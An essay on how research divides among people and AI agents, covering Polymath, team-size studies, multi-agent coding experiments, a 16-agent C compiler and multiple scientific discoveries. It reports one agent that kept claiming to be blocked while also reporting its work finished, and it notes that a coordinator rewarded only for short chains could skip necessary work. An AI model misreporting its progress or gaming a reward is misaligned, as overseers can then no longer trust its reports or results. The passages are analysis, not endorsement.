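In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked whether many people could do mathematics together. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes his idea as many small contributions on a public website instead of intensive private work by a few mathematicians. He and Terence Tao hosted much of the discussion on their blogs. The first Polymath project looked for an elementary proof of a special case of a theorem about multidimensional tic-tac-toe. The eighth improved on Yitang Zhang's result about gaps between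 prime numbers.

Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, analysed all the posts from five projects that led to peer-reviewed papers.

| Project | Contributors | Posts | Posts per contributor | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath 1 | 118 | 1,867 | 15.8 | 5 months |
| Polymath 4 | 63 | 545 | 8.7 | 11 months |
| Polymath 5 | 107 | 2,586 | 24.2 | 33 months |
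| Polymath 8 | 199 | 3,363 | 16.9 | 14 months |
| Polymath 15 | 57 | 1,021 | 17.9 | 15 months |

A few people did most of the writing. In four of the projects, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts, and in Polymath 4 the most active 20% did. For Polymath 8, this means about 20 people averaged about 135 posts each, while the other 179 averaged fewer than four. The most active contributors also replied to one another more often than expected from their post counts.

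Gargiulo and colleagues found that a single post from an occasional contributor could still turn the work in a new direction. *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) cites Cranshaw and Kittur's study of the first project, in which they found that almost everyone had contributed something influential, although Gowers, Tao and a few others wrote most of the content. Opening a problem to a hundred people thus seems to be a good way to find the one who happens to know the right trick, though a small core still did most of the work of building on it.

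Gargiulo and colleagues also report that the number of posts grows faster than the number of contributors. They think that occasional visitors make the regulars more productive. But the cause may instead be a promising idea, which attracts visitors and gives the regulars more to write about. The number of posts also doesn't measure progress, and the totals for the five projects show no clear advantage of size. The largest had slightly fewer posts per contributor than the smallest.

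More posts also mean more reading, which people can't divide if everyone needs to know the whole argument. At two minutes a post, reading all of Polymath 8 would take one person 112 hours. For all 199 contributors, that would total over 22,000 hours.

*Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) examined a much shorter project, in which 27 people solved a set problem in 74 minutes with 174 comments. About 23% of the comments were mainly clarifications, references to other comments, or social remarks. That share is a rough measure of coordination overhead, though it leaves out the time people spent reading. We can't calculate a speedup without knowing how long one of the 27 would have needed alone.

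The records could also be used to estimate how much of the work had to be done in order. Contributors to the first project numbered their comments and referred back to earlier ones. Tracing these references back from the finished proof would give the longest chain of ideas in which each used the one before. The estimate would be rough, because people don't cite everything they use and a different proof might have had a shorter chain.

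### Large and small research teams

Most research teams don't leave such a record, so researchers compare what the teams publish. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Small teams tended to open new directions, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas.

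Their measure depends on what later papers cite:

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

In this formula, a is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite the references but not the work. The score is 1 if all of these papers cite the work but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both. Papers that cite only the references move the score towards zero.

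Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli object in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that reference lists have grown longer over the years, which lowers the score whether or not the work is original. Suppose a paper has a = 30, b = 10 and c = 60, so D is 0.2. If it had listed more references, ten of the 30 papers counted in a might also cite one of the added references, and another 100 papers might cite only the added references. Then a = 20, b = 20 and c = 160, and D falls to zero although the discovery is the same. Teams have also grown over the decades, so a fair comparison of team sizes has to allow for the year and the length of the reference list.

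Even a perfect measure of originality wouldn't show how well research divides, because scientists choose the size of a team to suit the problem. A project that has to build and run a huge detector needs many people. Splitting that team into ten small ones wouldn't give ten original discoveries, because none of them could run the detector. But if four people can handle a problem, ten teams of four could try ten approaches with much less coordination than one team of forty.

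## Teams of AI agents dividing one task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a job over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web search and choosing each step based on the results so far. Several agents can share a job as people do, but teams of agents are much easier to study. Researchers can give the same job to one agent and to five, and repeat each run as often as their budget allows, whereas nobody can rerun a late software project without the people who joined it.

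### Twenty functions and five agents

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), timed teams of one to five agents on three small programming jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing pictures. All the agents in a team ran the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each job consisted of 20 functions, each in its own file, and the researchers supplied tests that the agents could run.

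Each job came in three versions, which differed in how many functions depended on one another. The highly parallel version had a chain of two functions and 18 independent ones. The chain had ten functions in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial one. In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before the agents started and gave each chain to a single agent.

The researchers compared the results with Amdahl's formula, using parallel shares of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. They treat the formula as an upper limit, but it is too strict for these jobs because it assumes that the other agents wait while one works through the chain. In fact, the other agents can write the independent functions during that time. The table compares the formula with the best possible schedule, assuming that all functions take equally long and coordination takes no time.

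| Version | Functions in the chain | Formula, two agents | Best schedule, two agents | Formula, five agents | Best schedule, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 1.82 | 2 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

In the mixed version, a second agent can double the speed by writing the ten independent functions while the first works through the chain, but a third agent can't shorten the job any further.

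As predicted, the highly parallel jobs sped up most and the highly serial ones least. The typical speedup on the highly parallel jobs was 2.19, significantly below the prediction of Amdahl's formula and further below the speedup of the best schedule. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of this shortfall. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't fall significantly below the formula's prediction. On the highly serial jobs, the average speedup was 1.13, fairly close to the ceiling of 1.25.

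Part of the shortfall probably arose because the agents worked in rounds, and a new round began only when the slowest agent had replied. The slowest agent typically took 2.64 seconds longer than the average. This resembles Gunther's ten researchers all arriving at once to see the same supervisor. The functions were also very small (one of them adds two numbers), so a few seconds' delay mattered a great deal. Agents with an hour of work each might come closer to the best schedule.

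On the highly serial jobs, the teams also used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent for that 13% gain in speed. Agents with nothing to do kept writing messages. In one mixed job, 45% of the replies from a Gemini team contributed nothing to the work, and many of these were offers of help or congratulations to the agent working through the chain.

### Letting the agents choose

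In a second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own functions and discuss who should do what. The median speedup across all jobs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical team that organised itself took about 14% longer than one agent.

The agents interfered with one another's work. They edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files that a teammate had finished, and tried to write functions before the ones they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. In one run, three agents claimed the first function, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. In another run, an agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked, although it also reported that the code for the remaining functions was written and passed its tests.

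Letting agents choose their own work reduced the wait for slow agents. The typical gap between the slowest agent and the average fell to 1.42 seconds, because agents that had finished could take over work that others hadn't started. But this saved little time compared with the time lost to conflicts and discussion. Larger teams sent more messages and used more tokens without becoming faster.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the teams that organised themselves. The program in the first experiment already had the dependencies between functions, and its planning added nothing to the measured time. In most real projects, somebody has to discover the dependencies. On the other hand, Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that failed to finish within a fixed number of rounds and left out those that never finished. All 91 retries were in the second experiment, so the median of 0.88 may be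 too favourable. They also relied on the agents to report when a function was complete, without checking that it passed its tests.

Larger teams don't necessarily use tokens more efficiently either. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents write web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, so beyond that size total token use grew faster than the team. This isn't evidence that eight agents are fastest, because tokens per agent would fall as a team grew even if the agents merely divided a fixed amount of work.

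### Rebuilding context and reconciling results

A new copy of a language model has the same general knowledge as the others, but it doesn't know what they have decided about the current project. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, built around this problem, for deciding when to divide work among agents. It identifies two kinds of extra work that a lone agent avoids. The first is rebuilding context, because each agent has to work out conventions and decisions that the planning agent already knew. The second is reconciling results when agents who worked separately have used different names, formats or assumptions.

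The planning agent first arranges the subtasks in layers, so that each layer depends only on earlier ones. A lone agent does the subtasks of a layer one after another, so it needs the sum of their times. A team needs the time of the longest subtask plus the two extra costs. Dividing the layer saves time only if

sum of all subtasks > longest subtask + rebuilding context + reconciling results

This rule is hard to apply in advance because language models are bad at predicting how long they will take. They tend to give the time a person would need. For 59 subtasks, the model's predictions of its working time had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the actual times, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Its predictions of how many tokens it would write were better, with a correlation of 0.77. SquidAgent therefore measures all the work in tokens.

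SquidAgent also tries to reduce the overhead of rebuilding context and reconciling results. Each worker starts as a copy of the planning agent, with its whole conversation so far, so it already knows the plan, unlike the newcomers in Brooks's example, who needed training first. Before the copies start, the planning agent writes down the conventions they should share. SquidAgent then treats the overhead of rebuilding context as zero and uses the length of these conventions as the overhead of reconciling results. It divides a layer only if the estimated cost for one agent is more than 1.9 times the estimated cost for a team, which leaves a margin for bad estimates.

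The table shows some of its decisions in three of the test jobs.

| Layer | Subtasks | Tokens for conventions | Cost for one agent ÷ cost for a team | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters of a mathematics textbook | 6 | 2,500 | 5.09 | Divide |
| Appendices to the textbook | 4 | 6,000 | 1.45 | One agent |
| Descriptions of a storage service's modules | 5 | 3,500 | 3.31 | Divide |
| Guides that cover all the modules | 3 | 3,000 | 1.64 | One agent |
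| Scripts that analyse climate data | 4 | 2,000 | 3.53 | Divide |
| Reports on the results | 3 | 5,000 | 0.93 | One agent |

If the six textbook chapters take 14,000 tokens each, for example, one agent needs 84,000 tokens and a team needs 14,000 + 2,500 = 16,500, which gives the ratio of 5.09. The appendices are shorter, but they have to use the exact symbols and theorem numbers of every chapter. If they take 3,400 tokens each, one agent needs 13,600 and a team needs 3,400 + 6,000 = 9,400. The four appendices can be written at the same time, but having to agree on details removes most of the benefit.

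Lin and colleagues tested SquidAgent on nine jobs of their own design, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout. SquidAgent took 483 seconds on average, while Claude Code, a single agent running the same model, took 1,232, or about 2.6 times as long. The speedup was 5.2 for a set of file compression programs but only 1.3 for a textbook. Another model scored the results against a checklist, and the two systems did about equally well, at 98.2% for SquidAgent and 97.1% for Claude Code.

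Some other multi-agent systems finished even sooner. AgentConductor took 229 seconds on average, but it delivered less than a quarter as many words as SquidAgent and scored 81.6%. Lin and colleagues therefore also compare words delivered per second, where SquidAgent was 2.2 times as fast as Claude Code and twice as fast as AgentConductor. This measure can mislead, because more words aren't always better. One task was to write a linear algebra tutorial in six files of 800 to 1,200 words each, or 4,800 to 7,200 words in total. SquidAgent wrote 6,806 words, while Claude Code wrote 11,955.

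The experiments also show that dividing everything is a poor policy. On four of the jobs, SquidAgent delivered 42.9 words per second, but only 29.1 when the researchers made it divide every layer with more than one subtask. Its speed also fell to 30.9 when the workers didn't inherit the planning agent's conversation, and to 32.6 without the shared conventions.

The formula makes the decision rule look more precise than it is. Lin and colleagues chose the margin of 1.9 using the textbook job, which was also one of the nine test jobs. Estimates for single subtasks could be wrong by a factor of two to five. In another job, SquidAgent divided a set of workshop handouts because the ratio was 2.00. When the researchers repeated the planning three times, the ratio was between 1.53 and 1.88, so the rule would have given the handouts to one agent. On three smaller jobs from an earlier paper, two of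 whose authors also worked on SquidAgent, SquidAgent was 1.5 times as fast as Claude Code. That figure is probably a better guide to jobs with little to divide than the average of 2.6.

### Dividing a fixed budget

SquidAgent's workers add computing capacity to a job. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead gave a team roughly the same total budget as one agent, so each member could take fewer steps. They measured the agents' success rate, not their speed.

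The study covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six collections of tasks. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator directed the agents. In the third, the agents discussed the task with each other, and the fourth had both a coordinator and discussion between agents. The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

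| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching many websites | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| System administration and similar computer tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%, but individual results varied greatly. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another looked at news and regulation and a third studied the effects on the business. A single agent had to go through these sources in turn and often covered them less thoroughly.

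The Minecraft tasks required the agents to make objects from raw materials. In one example, an efficient single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, put the stones in place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the list of available materials and a third to making the wall. Looking up the recipe took one step and all the agents could already see the materials, so the team needed only the third agent. The messages between the agents used up steps that the team could have spent on the task.

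Kim and colleagues also scored each collection of tasks for complexity. The financial tasks scored 0.41 and the Minecraft tasks 0.42, yet teams did very well on the financial tasks and very badly on the Minecraft ones. A task's complexity is therefore a poor guide to whether a team will help. It matters more whether agents can make progress on one part of the task without knowing the results of the others.

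The study's rule of thumb is that a team tends to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table fits this rule only partly. One kind of team improved on a single agent in the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Most of the gains on tasks below the threshold were small. The full statistical model does better than the rule, and correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the cases the researchers held back for testing. But it explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates.

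The Minecraft experiment shows that splitting a budget among agents can reduce the quality of the result as well as waste effort. A team has to compress its members' knowledge into messages, while a lone agent remembers everything it has seen. These results don't measure a serial fraction, because the four agents shared one budget, whereas each of the four workers in Amdahl's formula can do as much as a lone worker. A team with four full budgets might have done much better, though it would have used about four times as much in total.

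### Sixteen agents and one kernel

The experiments so far involved jobs that took minutes. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, Carlini describes a much larger job, in which 16 agents spent two weeks writing a C compiler, a program that translates the programming language C into instructions for a processor. He explains how he set up the team and what went wrong.

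The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 and had no coordinator. Each worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared version. To claim a task, an agent added a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. The agents mostly picked whatever seemed the most obvious next task.

At first this worked well because Carlini had collected large sets of tests for C compilers. Hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, so each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get it to compile a different existing program.

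The agents then got stuck trying to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling it was a single large test that could only pass or fail as a whole. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a C compiler that already compiled the kernel correctly. The agents compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with their own compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve a file that their own compiler had compiled, and the agents could narrow it down by giving more of those files to GCC. Different agents now found different faults and could fix them at the same time.

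Suppose that 20 of the kernel's files each reveal a different fault in the new compiler. When the agents compile the whole kernel, they all run into the same fault first. If each of the 16 agents instead gets one of the 20 files, chosen independently at random, they will work on about 11 different faults on average.

The method was less suited to faults that appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together. If each agent uses the new compiler for a random 5% of the files, it will select both files of such a pair only about once in 400 attempts. Carlini had to use another technique to find these pairs.

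So the agents had been stuck because of the way they tested the compiler. The faults could be fixed in any order, but a test of the entire kernel revealed them one at a time. In the terms used for the ninety-day research project, the order came from the method, and changing the method removed it. The new method required a reference compiler that was already correct and a kernel made up of separate files. A team writing the first compiler for a new language would have no equivalent of GCC and might have to find the faults one at a time.

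The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust in July 2026 is another example of work with a reference program. About 50 automated workflows reportedly handled 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or almost 1,000 lines per workflow per day. A port starts from a working program, whose division into files suggests how to split up the translation. Anyone unsure what a translated part should do can compare it with the original, and existing tests can show whether the parts work together. Designing a new program of that size would involve many more decisions that all the other work depends on.

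We can't calculate a speedup for either project, because nobody had one agent do the same job. Sixteen agents working for two weeks provide at most 32 weeks of agent time, but they spent some of it repeatedly fixing the same kernel faults. A lone agent wouldn't have repeated this work. It might also have spent less time finding its way around the code, since each of the nearly 2,000 sessions in the compiler project began without any memory of the earlier ones. Carlini had the agents keep notes on the state of the project so that new sessions could get started faster. He also assigned one agent to remove duplicate code.

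The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. The agents' computing cost just under $20,000. But the compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, and thought the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. If so, more agents of the same kind would probably have added little.

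Carlini also did an important part of the work himself. He says that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, and he came up with the comparison with GCC. While the agents were stuck on the kernel, progress depended on how soon he found a way to divide the work. The agents' two weeks therefore don't include all the time the compiler required. Willison (2026) makes a similar point in *The Claude C Compiler*, that program design and maintenance become more important as agents automate the writing of code. He draws it from a review of the compiler's code by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM.

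### Training agents to divide work

In the compiler project, a person worked out how to divide the work. Engineers can also train a model to divide its own jobs by rewarding it more when the longest chain of dependent steps is shorter. Moonshot AI used this approach for its agent swarm, in which a Kimi model directs many other agents.

Rewarding a coordinator for keeping the longest chain of sequential steps short is better than rewarding it for using more agents. Suppose the coordinator spends 10 steps planning and leaves 90 steps of work. If it gives four agents 60, 10, 10 and 10 steps to do in parallel, the job takes 70 steps from start to finish. If it gives three agents 30 steps each, the job takes 40. A reward for using more agents would favour the slower plan. A reward for a short chain also gives the coordinator no reason to divide work that has to happen in order, since dividing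 it wouldn't shorten the chain.

The reward has to include the accuracy of the result, or the model could shorten the chain by skipping necessary work. It also has to account for the total work done by all agents. Ten agents that all do the same 30 steps have the same longest chain as one agent that does them alone, so a reward based only on the chain's length wouldn't discourage redundancy.

Some evidence comes from ThreadWeaver, the branching language model whose training included a small bonus of this kind. Its longest path on the six mathematics tests was about 13% shorter than without branching, at almost the same accuracy. We can't tell how much of this modest gain came from the bonus, because ThreadWeaver had already learned to branch from examples.

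The gain could well be larger for agents that search the web or read documents, because they spend much of their time looking through sources that don't depend on one another. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the trained team with a single agent given as much training, and count the time the coordinator spends planning and combining the results. They would also need tasks in which nobody has marked the dependencies in advance, since finding them is the skill the training is supposed to teach.

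## Independent discovery of the same result

Scientists who don't know about one another can waste work by making the same discovery, just as the compiler agents wasted most of theirs by repeatedly fixing the same fault. Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. Sociologists call these multiple discoveries, or multiples, and call a discovery made by only one person or team a singleton. If most discoveries are multiples, extra researchers may add much less to knowledge than their number suggests.

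### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Kelly (2010) says in *Convergence* that they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five people with a claim to the steamboat and six with a claim to the electric railway, and suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

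In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, claiming that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are the cases that need explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other people later made again. Merton also pointed to scientists' worries about priority. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among his more plausible arguments, because people who hurry to publish evidently expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon.

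Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* makes a similar claim about technology. He cites surveys of hundreds of significant inventions and says that two or more independent teams produced almost all of them at nearly the same time. Those with only one inventor often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

We can't tell from these lists how common multiples are. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that their compilers looked for duplicates and didn't survey all ideas. If only 5% of 10,000 discoveries were multiples, a compiler who found them all could still list 500.

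The lists also depend on what counts as the same discovery. "The steamboat" covers many boats with different engines, and some worked much better than others. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that Lemley assumes simultaneous inventors had the same invention when they did not. John Howells and Ron Katznelson dispute Lemley's history of Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011). Lemley (2011), in *Lemley Responds*, rejects their argument and complains of personal attacks. Whoever is right about Edison, someone compiling a list can still make almost any invention count as a multiple, or not, by describing it more broadly or more narrowly.

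### The chance model

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested that chance could explain the pattern. Suppose that 1,000 results are within reach and that researchers who know nothing of one another's work have 1,000 successes between them. Each success is equally likely to fall on any of the results. The average is one success per result, but some results get several and others get none, much as the first raindrops leave some paving stones dry. If the average is μ, the share of results with exactly k successes follows the Poisson distribution:

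P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

The share of results that somebody finds is 1 − P(0), or 1 − e^(−μ). This is the formula for repeated attempts by a language model when there are very many attempts and each has a tiny chance of success.

| Average successes per result | Found | Found once | Found more than once | Multiples as a share of all finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
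| 2 | 86% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 4 | 98% | 7% | 91% | 93% |

With an average of one success per result, researchers find 63% of the results, and they find about 42% of those more than once. Doubling the effort raises the share found to 86%, or 1.37 times as many results. If there are 1,000 possible results, the first 1,000 successes produce 632 different ones and the next 1,000 add 233.

A lone researcher who remembered every earlier find would need only 632 successes to produce those 632 results. A group of N researchers who never communicate needs 1,000, so it is about 0.63N times as fast as the lone researcher. The loss comes from repeating each other's discoveries, not from steps that must happen in order. The doubled workforce would still reach 632 results in half the time. Over the full period it finds only 1.37 times as many results, because it keeps working after it has found most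 of them.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that discoveries are inevitable. If each result had four successes on average, triples and quadruples would each be more common than doubles. But Merton's 264 multiples were mostly doubles. The table compares his counts with what the model predicts for an average of one success per result.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Chance model |
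|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The fit is close for small groups of discoverers. In *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton summarises papers in which he tested the model on Merton's list, Ogburn and Thomas's list, and his own collection of 579 multiples. He found that chance explained the counts better than individual genius or the spirit of the times. He also concluded that researchers miss more than a third of the discoveries open to them, since P(0) is 37% when the average is one.

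That last conclusion is much weaker than the fit. Nobody can count the discoveries that were never made, so the figure comes entirely from the shape of the curve. In the model, the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3, so Merton's counts give a μ of about 0.85 and 43% of results never found. Simonton suspects that lists miss many multiples with few discoverers. If Merton's list missed half of the doubles, μ would be about 0.43 and the share never found would be 65%. In later simulations, Simonton let researchers hear of one another's successes and failures, and let some discoveries be easier than others. These versions produced the same pattern of doubles and triples but gave different numbers of discoveries that nobody made.

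Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a model in which news of a discovery discourages other people from making it again. Simonton replied that this effect would make the counts vary less than the Poisson distribution predicts, whereas they vary slightly more. But news could still have this effect, because differences in how many people pursue each discovery would make the counts vary more.

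### Famous problems and long tails

The Poisson model fails in the last row of the table, where it predicts fewer than one case with six or more discoverers and Merton had 11. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) also reports a few discoveries with far more discoverers than the model predicts, both in Simonton's largest collection, which contains 1,434 multiples, and in 880 cases from a database of protein structures.

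Unequal attention can lead many researchers to the same result, even if they are all equally good at research. Suppose there are 1,000 possible results and 1,000 successes, and 100 of the results are famous problems that share half the successes. Each famous problem is then solved five times on average, while the other 900 results share the remaining 500 successes. About 38 results will have six or more discoverers, and researchers will find only 483 different results, compared with 632 if they had spread their effort evenly.

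Li and colleagues also looked for multiples in the citations of more than 40 million articles. They picked influential papers that scored high on the disruption measure Wu, Wang and Evans used to compare research teams, and counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same earlier paper. In their view, the results contradict Merton's mathematics but support his belief that discoveries are inevitable.

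The second conclusion doesn't follow from the counts, because two papers can replace the same predecessor and still say different things. One of their examples is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had drawn on Franklin's measurements, so the discoveries were hardly independent. The citation measure can also miss real cases of independent discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that if one twin paper cites the other, every later paper that cites both lowers the citing twin's score, as if the cited twin were older work that the citing twin had failed to replace.

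### How often researchers are scooped

A better estimate requires a record of all the work in a field, including the work that came second. Clancy reviews several attempts to approximate such a record. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. 63% of them said somebody else had published their result first at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. At that rate, a scientist would need about 40 projects to have a 63% chance of being scooped at least once, so the two answers are roughly consistent.

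Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists deposit three-dimensional protein structures. Teams usually deposit a structure before they publish it, and it stays confidential until publication, so the records show when two teams were finishing the same work. Painter and colleagues looked for technical terms that several papers in evolutionary medicine introduced in the same year. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds studied disputes at the US patent office, which until 2013 had to decide who invented something first when two groups applied for the same patent.

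| Evidence | Sample | Share duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom's survey | 1,947 academics, 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein's protein structures | Protein Data Bank, 1999–2017 | 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and colleagues' new terms | 3,488 terms, 2007–2011 | 5.6% of terms |
| Patent disputes | 1,329 decisions, against 6.3 million applications | 0.02% of applications |

The figure for new terms is probably too high, because it includes authors who used the same new word in two of their own papers. Hill and Stein also match proteins loosely, counting closely related ones as the same. Michaël Bikard found 10,927 pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite in the same parentheses. Many appeared back to back in one issue of a journal, which is how editors often acknowledge a shared discovery. His method needs several citations to both papers and access to the full text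 of the articles that cite them, so it produces a good collection of independent discoveries but doesn't measure how often they happen.

These rates are far below the 42% in the chance model. If 2.9% of discoveries are multiples, the model gives an average of 0.06 successes per result, and doubling the effort would produce 1.94 times as many discoveries instead of 1.37. The more accurate figure depends on the kind of discovery. The old lists consist of famous discoveries, while the modern samples consist mostly of ordinary ones.

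Important work attracts more duplication. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Hill and Stein also found that teams determine the most promising protein structures faster but less accurately. Competition can therefore reduce quality as well as waste effort, because somebody may have to redo the rushed work.

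All these measures leave out people who abandoned a project when they heard that another team had finished, so the true redundancy must be higher than the share of published duplicates, by an unknown amount.

### Duplication after publication

People also repeat discoveries that have been public for years. *Re-inventing Willis* traces a mathematical model of how families grow or die out back to work by Bienaymé and Cournot in the 1840s. Galton and Watson found it again in the 1870s, as did at least five more groups over the following century, some while studying genes and others chain reactions.

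Better communication could prevent some duplicate discoveries, but perhaps not many. In 2000 the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent. Clancy reports that this reduced the number of later applications overlapping with pending ones by only 5% to 15%. Some of the remaining applicants may not have searched the records, and others may have known about the earlier invention and tried to patent a variation.

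### Duplicates as a sign of order

Ogburn and Thomas's question about the electric railway suggests another way to read the lists. Nobody could build one before electric motors existed, and several people did soon afterwards. If multiples cluster because a missing piece has just become available, they are evidence that discoveries have to happen in a certain order, and that more researchers could not have made them much earlier.

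The clustering is weak evidence, however, because few people try to make a discovery again once it is well known. Duplicates therefore have to fall close together, even if the discovery had been possible for a century. Simonton makes this point with a version of the chance model in which communication alone produces near-simultaneous discoveries.

We can separate the two explanations by looking at communities that couldn't read each other's work. After the First World War began, scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85%, and Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year. Soviet and American mathematicians also spent decades on different problems. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.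 The Americans had put their effort elsewhere, and were evidently not waiting for an earlier result that would have made the Soviet discoveries inevitable.

These cases count against the idea that every discovery happens at a set time, but they don't show that order is unimportant. Both sides had inherited the same earlier mathematics and could build on it in different directions. Clancy thinks the central body of knowledge would probably have developed in much the same way without any particular scientist, but many of the more peripheral parts would not. He calculates that if a lost paper has a 2% to 3% chance of being rediscovered each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody would replace it within 20 years. At 10% a year, which he considers plausible for important work, that chance is 12%.

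Teams can also duplicate work when discoveries must come in order. Suppose each discovery in a chain builds on the one before. Every team needs two years to master the previous result, and then has a one-in-eight chance per year of finding the next. One team takes an average of ten years per discovery. N teams take an average of 2 + 8/N years until the first succeeds. Suppose also that the others keep working for another year before they hear about it.

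| Teams | Years per discovery | Speedup | Chance of a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 | 12% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 68% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 91% |

The speedup can't exceed five, because the two years of study are a serial fraction of 20%. Duplicates become very common as the speedup approaches that limit. Frequent duplicates in a field can mean that extra teams are no longer bringing the next discovery much closer, or that too many teams have chosen the same problem while other problems go unstudied. The remedy is to shorten the study period in the first case and to move some teams to other problems in the second.

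### What a second discovery is worth

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, objected to plans for eliminating "wasteful duplication" from research. We usually know which scientists solved a problem but not which ones tried and failed. If a funding agency sees that three teams made the same discovery and supports only one team next time, that team may fail.

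He proposed looking for the best amount of redundancy, the point beyond which more teams hardly raise the chance of a solution. If each team independently has a 20% chance of solving a problem within five years, five teams have a 67% chance, ten have 89% and twenty have 99%. A second team adds almost nothing on a routine problem that one competent team will almost certainly solve, but the second ten teams might be worth paying for on a basic problem that much other work depends on.

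The fastest of several teams is also likely to finish sooner than a single team would. If a team's time is equally likely to be anything from two to eight years, a single team takes five years on average, and the fastest of five takes three. The speedup is 1.7 for up to five times the work.

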